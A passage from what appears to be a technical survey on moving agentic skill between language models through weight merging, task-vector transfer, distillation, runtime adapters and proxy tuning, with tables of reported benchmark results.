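Hitit and colleagues tried to isolate this difference by choosing three public models for mathematics and three for medicine. On Qwen3-8B, merging all six gave nearly the same scores in each domain as merging only that domain's three. They take this as evidence that specialists with distinct roles merge well. The test is weak because it compares the merges with each other, not with the original specialists. Both merges could have lost the same amount of skill, or stayed so close to the base model that the extra specialists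 hardly mattered. RAM kept most of the gains of three agents from different research groups, which is better evidence that public origin is not the main obstacle.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes merging harder

Researchers disagree about whether models trained by reinforcement learning are easier or harder to merge than supervised ones. The most controlled comparison, by Ren and colleagues, found that the reinforcement-learned models were easier to merge. They trained specialists from Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and document ranking, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training. They then merged the specialists in pairs and measured how much performance each lost on its own task.

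Across four merging rules, the reinforcement learning specialists lost between 7% and 17% of their scores on average, and the supervised specialists lost about 22% to 26%. Ren and colleagues report the supervised loss as 18% to 22% because their comparison uses an average of 61.5 for the five supervised specialists, when the correct average is 65.1. Logic puzzle scores fell the most under both kinds of training. Merging with TIES lowered them by 24% for the reinforcement learning specialists and by 58% for the supervised ones.

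Another experiment tested whether merging hurts a model because any change to its weights does, or because the other specialist's changes conflict with its own. Random changes of the same size did little harm to models trained with supervised or reinforcement learning. Moving a supervised model toward its merge partner clearly lowered its score, while a reinforcement learning model stayed stable. One reason may be that reinforcement learning changed the weights less. For mathematics, its task vector had a length of 0.78, compared with 6.5 for supervised training. In reinforcement learning, rewards vary less as the model improves and the updates shrink, whereas supervised training keeps pushing the model toward the examples.

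*Sparsity Curse*, by Wu and colleagues, reports large losses from merging pairs of public models. Most pairs were two mathematics models from the same base. On the MATH benchmark, 7-billion-weight models merged with standard methods scored 9 to 32 points below the average of the two originals. In the worst case, models scoring 80.1% and 77.6% merged into one that scored 46.7%. Every merge of reinforcement learning models scored below the base model's 71.5%, including those made with the method Wu and colleagues designed to fix the problem.

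The comparison with supervised models is less convincing. At 7 billion weights, the supervised merges scored about 13 points above the average of their two originals on MATH, but that average was low because one original scored only 45.5%. The merges scored about the same as the better original and the base model. They did beat both originals on the easier GSM8K problems. But at 1.5 billion weights, the supervised merges also lost 4 to 14 points on MATH.

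Some of the reported losses may be scoring errors. One 1.5-billion-weight coding model scored 57.3% on MATH but 4.8% on the much simpler GSM8K. The scoring program may have missed correct answers written in an unexpected form, and it could have done the same with merged models. The loss in coding is harder to explain this way. A mathematics model and a coding model scored 32.9% and 36.6% on a programming test, but standard merges of the two scored between 9.8% and 16.5%, even though the two models' changes had opposite signs at only 1.9% of the weights.

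The third study, *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026), merged three public reasoning models that different groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. The table averages test scores within each domain. The last column also includes general reasoning and coding.

| Model | Tool use | Mathematics | Average of four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.6 | 23.5 | 34.3 |
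| SimpleRL | 35.0 | 39.6 | 38.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2.3 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| General-Reasoner | 41.0 | 36.5 | 41.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.5 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| TIES | 1.2 | 41.9 | 32.8 |
| RAM | 1.2 | 43.2 | 32.7 |
| ResMerge | 37.6 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Merging did not harm mathematics here, and TIES and RAM both scored higher on it than any of the three original models. But both lost tool use, which Open-Reasoner-Zero had already lost during its own training. A task vector contains every change that training made to a model, including damage to other skills, and TIES and RAM probably passed on more of that damage than task arithmetic did. A developer who merges a tool-using agent with a reasoning model could lose the agentic skill in the same way.

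ResMerge splits each change to a weight matrix into its single strongest direction and the remainder. It builds the merge mainly from the remainders and adds the strongest directions back only to the extent that they agree across the specialist models. This raised the overall average only to that of the best original model.

### Why the three studies get different results

The general claims contradict each other, but the experiments mostly measure different things.

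| Study | Models merged | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Pairs from one team, trained on different tasks | Loss on each specialist's own task |
| Wu and colleagues | Public pairs, mostly both for mathematics | Difference from the originals' average |
| Sun and colleagues | Three public reasoning models with overlapping skills | Average that includes skills nobody trained |

Ren and colleagues have the better evidence on whether models trained by reinforcement learning or supervised training are easier to merge, because they used the same base model and tasks for both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge having trouble finding matched public models, but their results show that standard merging methods can fail badly on models trained by reinforcement learning, even when the models share a base.

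The share of weights changed in training doesn't explain why some models merge well and others badly. Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning changes few weights and that this makes the models fragile. But in the specialists that merged well for Ren and colleagues, training had changed between 21% and 25% of the weights, about the same share as in most of the models that merged badly. Both teams counted a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.00001. Wu and colleagues also suggest that RAM worked on agents because training had changed a larger share of the agents' weights. Yet the coding agent in that merge kept most of its gain, even though training had changed very few of its weights.

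Nearly perpendicular task vectors don't explain why merging fails either. Wu and colleagues found that two mathematics models trained from the same base had changed in nearly perpendicular directions in almost every layer. This supports the earlier caution against assuming that perpendicular task vectors mean different skills, although the two models' training data and methods were not identical.

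Merging probably works better when the tasks are distinct, but the failed merge of a mathematics and a coding model is a clear exception. The merging rule may be part of the cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, keep only the strongest part of each model's weight change from reinforcement learning and project it onto the main directions of the base model's weights. Mathematics and coding models merged this way beat the best single specialist at both 1.5 and 14 billion weights. So failure under standard rules doesn't show that the skills can't be combined.

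### Number of specialists and choice of base model

Plain averaging dilutes each specialist more as their number grows, but other merging rules can avoid much of this loss. Ren and colleagues found that, in merges of up to five models, specialists trained with reinforcement learning kept their skills better than supervised ones. Wang and colleagues' TIES merge of five specialists was about as good as joint training. The merges of twelve public models don't extend this finding, because their tests did not measure what each specialist had learned. There is little evidence on whether a language model can combine ten or twenty agentic specialists.

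A shared base model means exactly the same starting weights, not just the same architecture. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-7B, but Wu and colleagues found that the extra mathematics training had changed 97.7% of the weights. If a developer trains a specialist from the mathematics version but subtracts the general version to get its task vector, the vector will contain all the extra mathematics training as well as the new skill. Adding it to another model could do much more than the developer intended. The developer and an inspector therefore need to know the exact weights each specialist started from, which a family name such as Qwen2.5 doesn't identify.

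### Larger models and longer tasks

Larger models seem to lose less. Ren and colleagues repeated their TIES merges with three base models and found these changes in the specialists' scores:

| Base model | Mathematics, supervised | Mathematics, reinforcement learning | Instruction following, supervised | Instruction following, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.2% | −7.7% | −35.6% | −4.6% |
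| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.6% | −3.9% | −28.7% | −0.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | −6.8% | 0.0% | −17.7% | +0.4% |

The largest model comes from a different family, so its size may not be the only reason for the improvement. But UI-Venus-1.5 showed a similar pattern on phone tasks, where only the smallest of its three merged models lost skill.

None of these 2026 studies merged models with more than 70 billion weights. The largest merge with scores for the separate specialists is the 30-billion-weight version of UI-Venus-1.5. Hitit and colleagues cite earlier research on merging proprietary models of up to 64 billion weights. ByteDance released UI-TARS-2, which has 230 billion weights, in 2025 without scores for its specialists. Zhang, Yu and colleagues improved an in-house model on six of seven agentic coding tests by editing one model's weight changes rather than by merging several models.

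These studies also report no results for tasks that take hours. The closest evidence comes from the part of LIBERO with the longest tasks, where the TIES version of MergeVLA scored 79.4% and the specialist 95.0%. On the other three parts, the merged model scored only 3 to 4 points below the specialist.

Small losses in accuracy at each step could add up over a long task. If merging lowered an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.5%, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would fall from 90% to 61%. For 1,000 steps, it would fall from 37% to less than 1%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual loss could be much smaller, depending on whether merging also weakens this ability. Short tests of function calling don't measure that.

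## Can agentic skill be moved to a model that was never trained as an agent?

Agentic skill can probably be partly moved to a model that was never trained as an agent. A developer can add the weight change from training one model to a related model, or train the second model to imitate the first. In one direct test of adding the weight change, success with unfamiliar kinds of tools rose from 21.9% to 32.2%. However, the receiving model had already been trained on the tools' documentation, so it had some preparation for tool use.

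Both methods need an agent that someone has already trained. But some models that have only been pretrained can solve agent tasks when suitable software runs them in a loop, which complicates the claim that agentic training must have happened somewhere.

### Adding one model's training to another

Merging, as described so far, adds task vectors to the model they were trained from. Transfer adds them to a different model. Suppose training turns an older base model θ_old into θ_old′, and a newer version has weights θ_new. The developer computes

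θ_new′ = θ_new + λ(θ_old′ − θ_old).

If agentic training moved one weight from 0.120 to 0.127, and the same weight is 0.131 in the newer version, a transfer with λ = 1 sets it to 0.138. Ilharco and colleagues define the operation for any model of the same architecture, since each change then has a matching weight to be added to, but the resulting model may still be useless.

An early use was *Chat Vector* (2023), which continued pretraining Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Llama 2's chat version and its base (the "chat vector"). This enabled the Chinese model to follow instructions. Training the chat version on Chinese text instead made it lose some of what it had learned in chat training. It gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, averaged over seven categories, compared with 3.4% for a model that received the chat vector after the same Chinese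 training.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) moved task vectors between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1.

| Model | Instruction following (IFEval) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base + task vector from 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 |
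| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base + task vector from 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 |

The MATH scores depend mostly on where the task vector came from and little on which base model it was added to. The older base model scored 44.7 with the newer vector, far above the 28.8 of its own instruction-tuned version. The newer base model scored 29.9 with the older vector, about the same as the older instruction-tuned model.

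Lin and colleagues report that skills from reinforcement learning also carried over between versions of other model families. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) applied the same method to the 70-billion-weight Llama models with different scaling factors λ. Scores rose to a peak and then declined as λ grew.

### How closely related the models must be

Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled test on five snapshots from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. The first three come from the main stage, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and the last two from a second stage with more science and mathematics, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. They fine-tuned every snapshot on the same mathematics examples and added each task vector to the other snapshots. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

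| Receiving snapshot | Before | With its own fine-tuning | With the previous snapshot's vector | With the next snapshot's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 45.1% | – | 19.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 50.7% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 60.4% | 39.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 75.5% | 77.1% | – |

The last snapshot gained as much from the vector of the snapshot before it as from its own fine-tuning. But a vector from a distant snapshot could greatly reduce accuracy. Adding the first snapshot's vector to the last snapshot cut accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%.

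Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together in weight space, and that stronger models make better use of it. The second conclusion is less secure, because the two strongest snapshots are also very close to each other. Snapshot 4's vector did not improve snapshot 3, but this may instead be because the vector contained little mathematical skill. A task vector contains only what fine-tuning changed, and fine-tuning had improved snapshot 4 by only 11 points, since it had already learned most of its mathematics in pretraining.

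The same thing probably happens with agents. If a model learned most of its agentic skill from transcripts during pretraining, the task vector from its final reinforcement learning would contain only the skill added in that stage, and adding it to a base model that lacked the rest would help little.

### A direct test on tool use

Researchers have tried several ways of isolating what reinforcement learning adds. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) trains one copy of a model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same data, then subtracts the first copy's weights from the second's so that the knowledge in the data roughly cancels. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the plain difference between a reasoning model and its pretrained version to improve Japanese-language models.

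Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, applied the idea to agents. Their test gives the model only the names of the available tools, so it has to call them from memory. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the documentation of movie-related tools, then used reinforcement learning on movie tasks, with another language model simulating the tools' outputs. They subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it and called the difference a skill vector.

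For 20 other categories of tools, the researchers gave the model only the supervised training and then added the skill vector at full size. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%. Every category improved, including advertising, which rose from 0% to 16.7%. In one example, a user wanted to download an Instagram post from a private account, and the tool returned an error. The model without the vector made up tools, while the model with it handled the error.

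The vector evidently contained something more general than how to use movie tools. But the receiving model was well prepared for it. It was an instruction-tuned model from the same starting point as the source, it had learned the tools' documentation, and the supervised stage included the opening steps of recorded agent attempts to teach the format. Transferring the skill to a pretrained base model without this preparation would be harder. The tasks are also short compared with office or programming work that takes hours.

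Tang and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on the 20 new categories, so we don't know how much of the possible gain the vector delivered. They did make that comparison on a task where the model had to answer questions about ten long documents from memory. The vector raised accuracy from 32.9% to 44.6%. Reinforcement learning on the documents themselves reached 44.0% after 75 steps and 46.2% after 100 steps, which took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 processors. As with the chat vector, adding the skill last worked best. Adding it before the supervised training gave only 36.5%.

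### Robots and reasoning models

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cap Vector*, transferred spatial perception between robot policies. They started from a method called Spatial Forcing, which trains a policy to imitate demonstrations and also to match its internal picture of the scene to that of a separate 3D model. This helps, but the 3D model makes every training run more expensive. So they trained two copies of a policy on the same simulated tasks, one with the extra objective and one without, and subtracted:

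γ = θ_with − θ_without.

Both copies learned the tasks, so γ should contain mainly the spatial skill. They added γ to the pretrained policy and then fine-tuned the result on new tasks in the ordinary way. To keep this fine-tuning from erasing the added skill, they penalized weight changes Δ most where γ is large, using the sum of |γ_ij Δ_ij| over all weights.

On ten tasks in a different simulator, RoboTwin, success averaged 6.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.8% with the vector and 33.1% with Spatial Forcing itself. Two of the tasks, handing over a microphone and stacking bowls, accounted for 58% of the vector's gain. A vector taken from a larger set of 90 tasks raised the average only to 9.4%. Song and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to recognize the 90 tasks by their backgrounds and objects, a shortcut that doesn't help on other tasks. The vector also helped on physical robots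 at outside laboratories. For example, success at moving four test tubes in sequence rose from 0.36 to 0.53.

The receiving models in this experiment were already robot policies, and each still trained on demonstrations of its new tasks. The vector made that training more effective, but it didn't give the ability to act to a model that lacked it.

Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, used weight arithmetic to restore a skill that later training had suppressed. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but training them on answers alone can make them stop. The researchers fine-tuned four such models on answers alone, then blended each with its original. Of the blends that still reasoned on every calibration example, they chose the one closest to the fine-tuned model. Scores rose by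 an average of 5.56 points in the programming language Rust and 2.56 points in text summarization, for less than $10 per model. One model, OpenThinker, never reasoned after fine-tuning on Rust. After blending, it reasoned 98.6% of the time and scored 60.7 on Rust, compared with 56.9 for the original model.

Blending erased part of what some models had just learned. Qwen R1-D, for example, kept 56% of its gain in Rust. Since both models in each blend descend from the same reasoning model, the experiment can't show whether reasoning would transfer to a model that never had it. It does show that a skill that has disappeared from a model's behavior may be easy to restore for someone with the earlier weights.

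### Distillation

Distillation can move a skill between models of different shapes and sizes, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and does not use its weights. The simplest form trains the student to imitate transcripts of the teacher's attempts. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, fine-tunes its models on about 430,000 agent transcripts in programming, web search, office work and other areas. Most of the transcripts came from a separate model, GLM-5.2.

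The two routes are related mathematically. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) generates training text by favoring words that a fine-tuned model rates as much more likely than its pretrained version does. For a word v and a small weight change, that difference is approximately

log P(v; θ_post) − log P(v; θ_pre) ≈ (θ_post − θ_pre) · ∇log P(v; θ_pre).

The first factor on the right is the chat vector, so the generated text contains many of the words that adding the chat vector would make more likely. A model of any architecture can learn from this text.

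A weakness of imitation is that the student sees only situations the teacher got into. If the student books the wrong flight, it may have no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student act and the teacher score each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for the token y_t that the student chose in situation s_t as

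r_t = log π_T(y_t | s_t) − log π_θ(y_t | s_t),

where π_T and π_θ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. Suppose the student in the Lisbon example is about to pay without checking the budget. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat that action as one token. If the student gives it a probability of 50% and the teacher 5%, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training makes the action less likely. If the student happens to check the budget first, which it does 10% of the time and the teacher would do 60% of the time, the reward is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.8.

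The student gets a score for every token instead of one at the end, so there is no need to work out which of dozens of actions led to success. However, *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) explains that the common version of the algorithm counts only the immediate reward for each token and ignores how that token affects later situations. The teacher's scores therefore have to account for later consequences. For example, paying too early gets a low score because the teacher learned, probably through its own agentic training, that this tends to end badly.

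Unlike adding a weight difference, any form of distillation trains the receiving model, and a developer could declare it as a training run.

### Five teachers in one agent

Ant Group used distillation in UI-Venus-2, a complete agent that operates phones, websites and desktop computers. Its predecessor, UI-Venus-1.5, combined three specialists by TIES merging. According to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), the team switched to distillation to reduce interference from merging independently trained specialists.

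The team trained two general models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, on a large collection of transcripts of interface use. It then used reinforcement learning to produce a specialist for each of five domains: locating elements on a screen, solving CAPTCHAs, phones, websites and desktop computers. This reinforcement learning was offline, meaning that for the phone, web and desktop tasks the team scored individual steps from recorded attempts. The specialists then taught a single student through multi-teacher distillation, which *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as sending each task to the teacher for its domain.

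The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* changes the standard method in two ways. A response typically contains a long stretch of reasoning followed by a short action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and only the action affects the device. The team therefore adjusts the training signal according to what the student got wrong:

- If the whole action is correct, there is nothing to fix, and the signal is switched off.
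- If the student rightly chose to click but picked the wrong place, the signal on the action gets stronger.
- If it scrolled when it should have clicked, training concentrates on the type of action and ignores the scrolling distance, which no longer matters.

The teacher also gets a hint about the correct type of action, which the student is not given. The hint makes the teacher a better judge than it would be without it.

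| Model | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | OSWorld 2.0 (long desktop tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.8% | 41.8% | 0.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 80.2% | 70.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.3% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 84.0% | 80.5% | 2.8% |

These are large gains, but they come from all three stages together. The main results compare the student with other companies' models, not with its own teachers or a merge of them, so they don't show how much skill survived the distillation or whether merging would have done worse. The starting models also had considerable skill already, since even the smaller one completed two in five of the standard desktop tasks. The larger student still failed almost all the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which can take hundreds of actions, completing 3 of 108.

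### Does agentic training only move elsewhere?

These cases suggest that composition can move agentic training to another model, another company or an earlier date, but can't remove the need for it. The reasoning is that adding and subtracting weights creates no skill that training hadn't already produced, and that a student learns to act from a teacher that can act. Tang and colleagues needed reinforcement learning on movie tools to get their skill vector, and UI-Venus-2 needed five trained specialists. If this is right, every capable agent has agentic training somewhere in its lineage, and an inspector who could trace all of it would find that training.

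The five-domain experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this, because the specialists trained on mathematics, coding, science and instruction following barely improved at calling functions. But all of them started from a model that had already learned from hundreds of thousands of agent conversations, so their scores can't show that a model without any agentic training would lack this skill.

Models fresh from pretraining provide a more direct test. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six open base models as agents without changing any weights. Their software presents the task as a document for the model to continue, in which reasoning alternates with commands and the computer's replies. When the model writes a command, the software runs it, pastes in the result and lets the model continue. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500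 real software problems, the models solved between 4% and 39% on a single attempt.

The models had some help. Each document began with three steps from a trained agent's attempt at the same problem. These steps showed the model what an agent's work looks like and could show how the code was organized, but they didn't give away the solution. The software also gave a short hint the first time a model repeated itself or tried to submit without editing anything.

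Qin and colleagues also tested the finished versions of two of the six, which shows roughly what later training adds.

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B finished | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Ran tests | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Revised the code properly after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
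| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |

The base models already explored, edited and tested, but they were much worse than the finished models at recovering from failure and completing tasks. The comparison is approximate because the finished models ran in ordinary agent software without the three opening steps.

Some of this ability may come from agent transcripts in a base model's pretraining data. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a 2-billion-weight model that goes through a deliberate stage of agentic pretraining. After that stage, its base version has agentic skills close to those of a base model twice its size. Qin and colleagues knew what went into each training stage of their own model, so they could measure the effect. The model solved 10.15% of the problems at the end of the second stage, before it had seen any agent transcripts, and 27.30% at the end of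 the third, which introduced them. The third stage also lengthened the text the model trained on from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which would by itself help with long tasks, so the transcripts can't account for the whole gain.

The 10% fix rate is the more serious problem for the argument, because that model had no agentic reinforcement learning and no deliberately added transcripts, yet 97% of its tool calls were already valid. Ordinary pretraining text contains many records of people working at a computer, and the document format takes advantage of its resemblance to them. Non-agentic training can also prepare a model for agentic training. The model in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) first learns to repair software without working as an agent, then adapts to agent work using 5,016 transcripts.

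The surrounding software also makes a large difference. Qin and colleagues ran the Qwen3.5-35B base model on 100 of the problems with four document formats. It solved 4.3% when everything had to be in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33.0% with a mixture of plain headings and tags. An inspector who tested it only with JSON would have wrongly concluded that it could barely act as an agent.

The argument therefore holds for the transfer methods, which pass on skill that some earlier training produced. It also fairly describes the more reliable agents in these experiments. It fails as a general rule because the earlier training need not look agentic. That training could be reinforcement learning in simulated apps, a few hundred thousand transcripts mixed into pretraining, or, for a modest level of skill, ordinary text. An inspector who looked only for agentic reinforcement learning would find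 the first and miss the other two.

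## Can agentic skill be attached while a model is running?

An operator can give a running model agentic skill without changing the base model's stored weights. The most reliable way is to load an adapter, which standard serving software and commercial services already support. A small tuned model can also influence which words a large one outputs, but the main experiments cover mathematics, science and coding, not agent tasks. Developers have also trained small models to plan and to call larger models as tools. The small models score well on agent benchmarks when used this way, though in the best-documented case most of the gain came from the larger models.

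### Adapters loaded for each request

Keeping an adapter separate gives the same output as merging it. For an input x, the adapted layer computes

W′x = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax).

The computer works out Wx from the base weights as usual and then adds the adapter's part. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that part takes less than 1% as many multiplications as Wx.

Every request uses the same W, so a server can compute that part for many requests together and then add a different adapter's contribution to each. A single copy of the base model can serve the plain model to one user, a booking agent to another and a coding agent to a third, all at the same time. If the operator had merged each adapter into W, the server would need a full copy of the model for each agent.

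Two systems from 2023 made it practical to attach adapters to a running model on a large scale. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) runs a mixture of adapters on a graphics processor almost as fast as a single one. It served 12 times as many tokens per second as existing systems and added only 2 milliseconds per token. Copying an adapter into the processor's memory took about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 to produce one token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps thousands of adapters in a machine's ordinary memory and copies to the graphics processor only those that current requests need.

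This is now a standard feature of serving software. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program, users select an adapter by putting its name in a request where the model's name would normally go, according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes a similar feature built on techniques from both 2023 systems. vLLM can also replace an adapter with a newer version under the same name while the server keeps running, so the name in a request doesn't identify a fixed set of weights. Developers use such replacement in reinforcement learning, where the adapter keeps changing as the server produces new attempts.

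Fireworks, a company that hosts models, lets customers attach adapters in two ways, according to its *Deploying Trained Models*. They can load many adapters onto one base model and choose among them with each request, or have a single adapter merged when the deployment starts. Separate adapters often lengthen the wait for the first token by 10% to 30% and lower the maximum throughput under heavy use. A merged adapter and its base model can remain separate files on disk, even though the server holds their combined weights in memory. Customers can also upload adapters trained elsewhere, so the company running an agent may not have trained the agent's adapter.

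Apple offered adapters for the language model built into its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, and the training data could include tool calls. But an adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so app developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated the model. Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*.

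### Agents made of several adapters

The serving documentation shows that an operator can attach almost any adapter, but not that the result will be a good agent. Evidence for that comes from the AppWorld agent by Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, where attaching the adapter nearly doubled the base model's score. Adapters also do well on shorter tool-calling tasks. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, found that adapters trained by imitation scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons with methods that used reinforcement learning.

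One agent can also use several adapters in turn. In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) trained three adapters for the same base model, each to imitate its part of recorded agent transcripts. The planning adapter reasons about the question and picks a tool, such as a web search. The action adapter writes the search terms and makes the call. The reflection adapter reads everything so far and decides whether to answer or continue. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, the system correctly answered 38.9% of questions on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and 69.3% on ScienceQA. The adapters have rank 8 and change only two kinds of attention matrix, so each has about 3.4 million weights, or 0.04% as many as the base.

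These scores don't separate what the adapters contribute from what the base model could already do, but another result in the same paper suggests that the adapters' small contribution matters. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has processed to avoid recomputing them. When Jeon and colleagues made the three roles share all of these results, ignoring differences between adapters, average accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points. When the roles shared only the base model's part and kept each adapter's part separate, it fell by at most 0.7 points.

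An adapter can switch on partway through a conversation. In *Activated LoRA* (2025), the adapter affects only the text that follows a particular sequence of tokens. For example, the base model could discuss Lisbon hotels with its ordinary weights and use a booking adapter only to call the airline's app. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) reports about the same accuracy as with ordinary adapters, except for a slight loss on more complex tasks, such as those with outputs of several tokens. Most tool calls are several tokens long, so results on simple classification tasks may not carry over to agents.

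### Steering a large model's word choices

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Proxy tuning changes the scores of a large model M with the help of two small models, an untuned one (M⁻) and a tuned version of it (M⁺):

P(next token) = softmax[s_M + λ(s_M⁺ − s_M⁻)].

Here, s is a model's scores and λ sets the strength of the effect, usually 1. The difference in parentheses plays the same role as a task vector, but it is made of scores instead of weights, so the small models can have a different shape and size from the large one. In the basic method, all three models must split text into the same set of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining the predictions byte by byte.

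Suppose the large model in the Lisbon example has to choose between paying now and checking the budget first, and treat each action as one token. The large model scores paying at 2.0 and checking at 1.0, which gives checking a probability of 27%. The small untuned model's scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and the small tuned model's are 0.5 and 2.0, so tuning lowered the score for paying by 1.0 and raised that for checking by 1.5. Adding those differences to the large model's scores gives 1.0 and 2.5, which raises the probability of checking to 82%.

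*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy tuning with Llama 2. The researchers used the 7-billion-weight chat model and its untuned version to steer the untuned 70-billion-weight model. Averaged over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-weight model and Meta's own chat model of that size. It closed nearly the whole gap on following instructions and avoiding toxic text, but only 53% of it on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

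Two later papers applied the same formula to reasoning. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used small models trained by reinforcement learning to steer larger models that had only been pretrained. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered a 32-billion-weight model with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had learned to reason by imitation. The table compares the steered models with the small tuned models that steered them.

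| Experiment and test | Large model alone | Small tuned model alone | Large model, steered | Large model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: 70B steered by 7B, GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Liu: 70B steered by 7B, CodexEval (coding) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Liu: 70B steered by 7B, DS-1000 (coding) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Ouyang: 32B steered by 14B, MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
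| Ouyang: 32B steered by 14B, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| Zhang, Khalifa: 32B steered by 1.5B, average of six tests | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

In several rows, the small tuned model already has most of the improvement. On MATH500, the steered 32-billion-weight model scored only 2.5 points higher than the 14-billion-weight model alone. On one coding test, the small model alone did better than the steered model. The operator also has to run all three models at once, which for that MATH500 result means 60 billion weights instead of 32 billion. Much smaller guides need less computation but are less effective. A 1.5-billion-weight pair closed 40% of the gap on MATH500, compared with 95% for the 14-billion-weight pair, although part of this difference may come from a mismatch in the prompts used with the smallest models.

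Ouyang and colleagues propose an explanation for why steering works. They took solutions written by the 32-billion-weight model after reinforcement learning and fed them, one token at a time, to the same model without that training. At 95% of positions, the untrained model's first choice was the token the trained model had written. The two models differed mainly where the trained model started to check its work, backtrack or try another approach. If reinforcement learning changes so few choices, a small model may be able to supply most of the changes.

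None of these three papers has a steered model act in an environment. The format of tool calls is probably not the main obstacle, since more than 99.7% of the steered Llama 2 models' solutions to arithmetic problems used an answer format that only the small model had been taught. A more serious problem is that the small model has to give useful guidance on a history written mostly by the large model, and in an agent task that history could include dozens of actions and their results. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch on their reasoning tests by training the small model further on problems that exactly one of the two models got right, but the average score rose only from 42.5 to 43.5.

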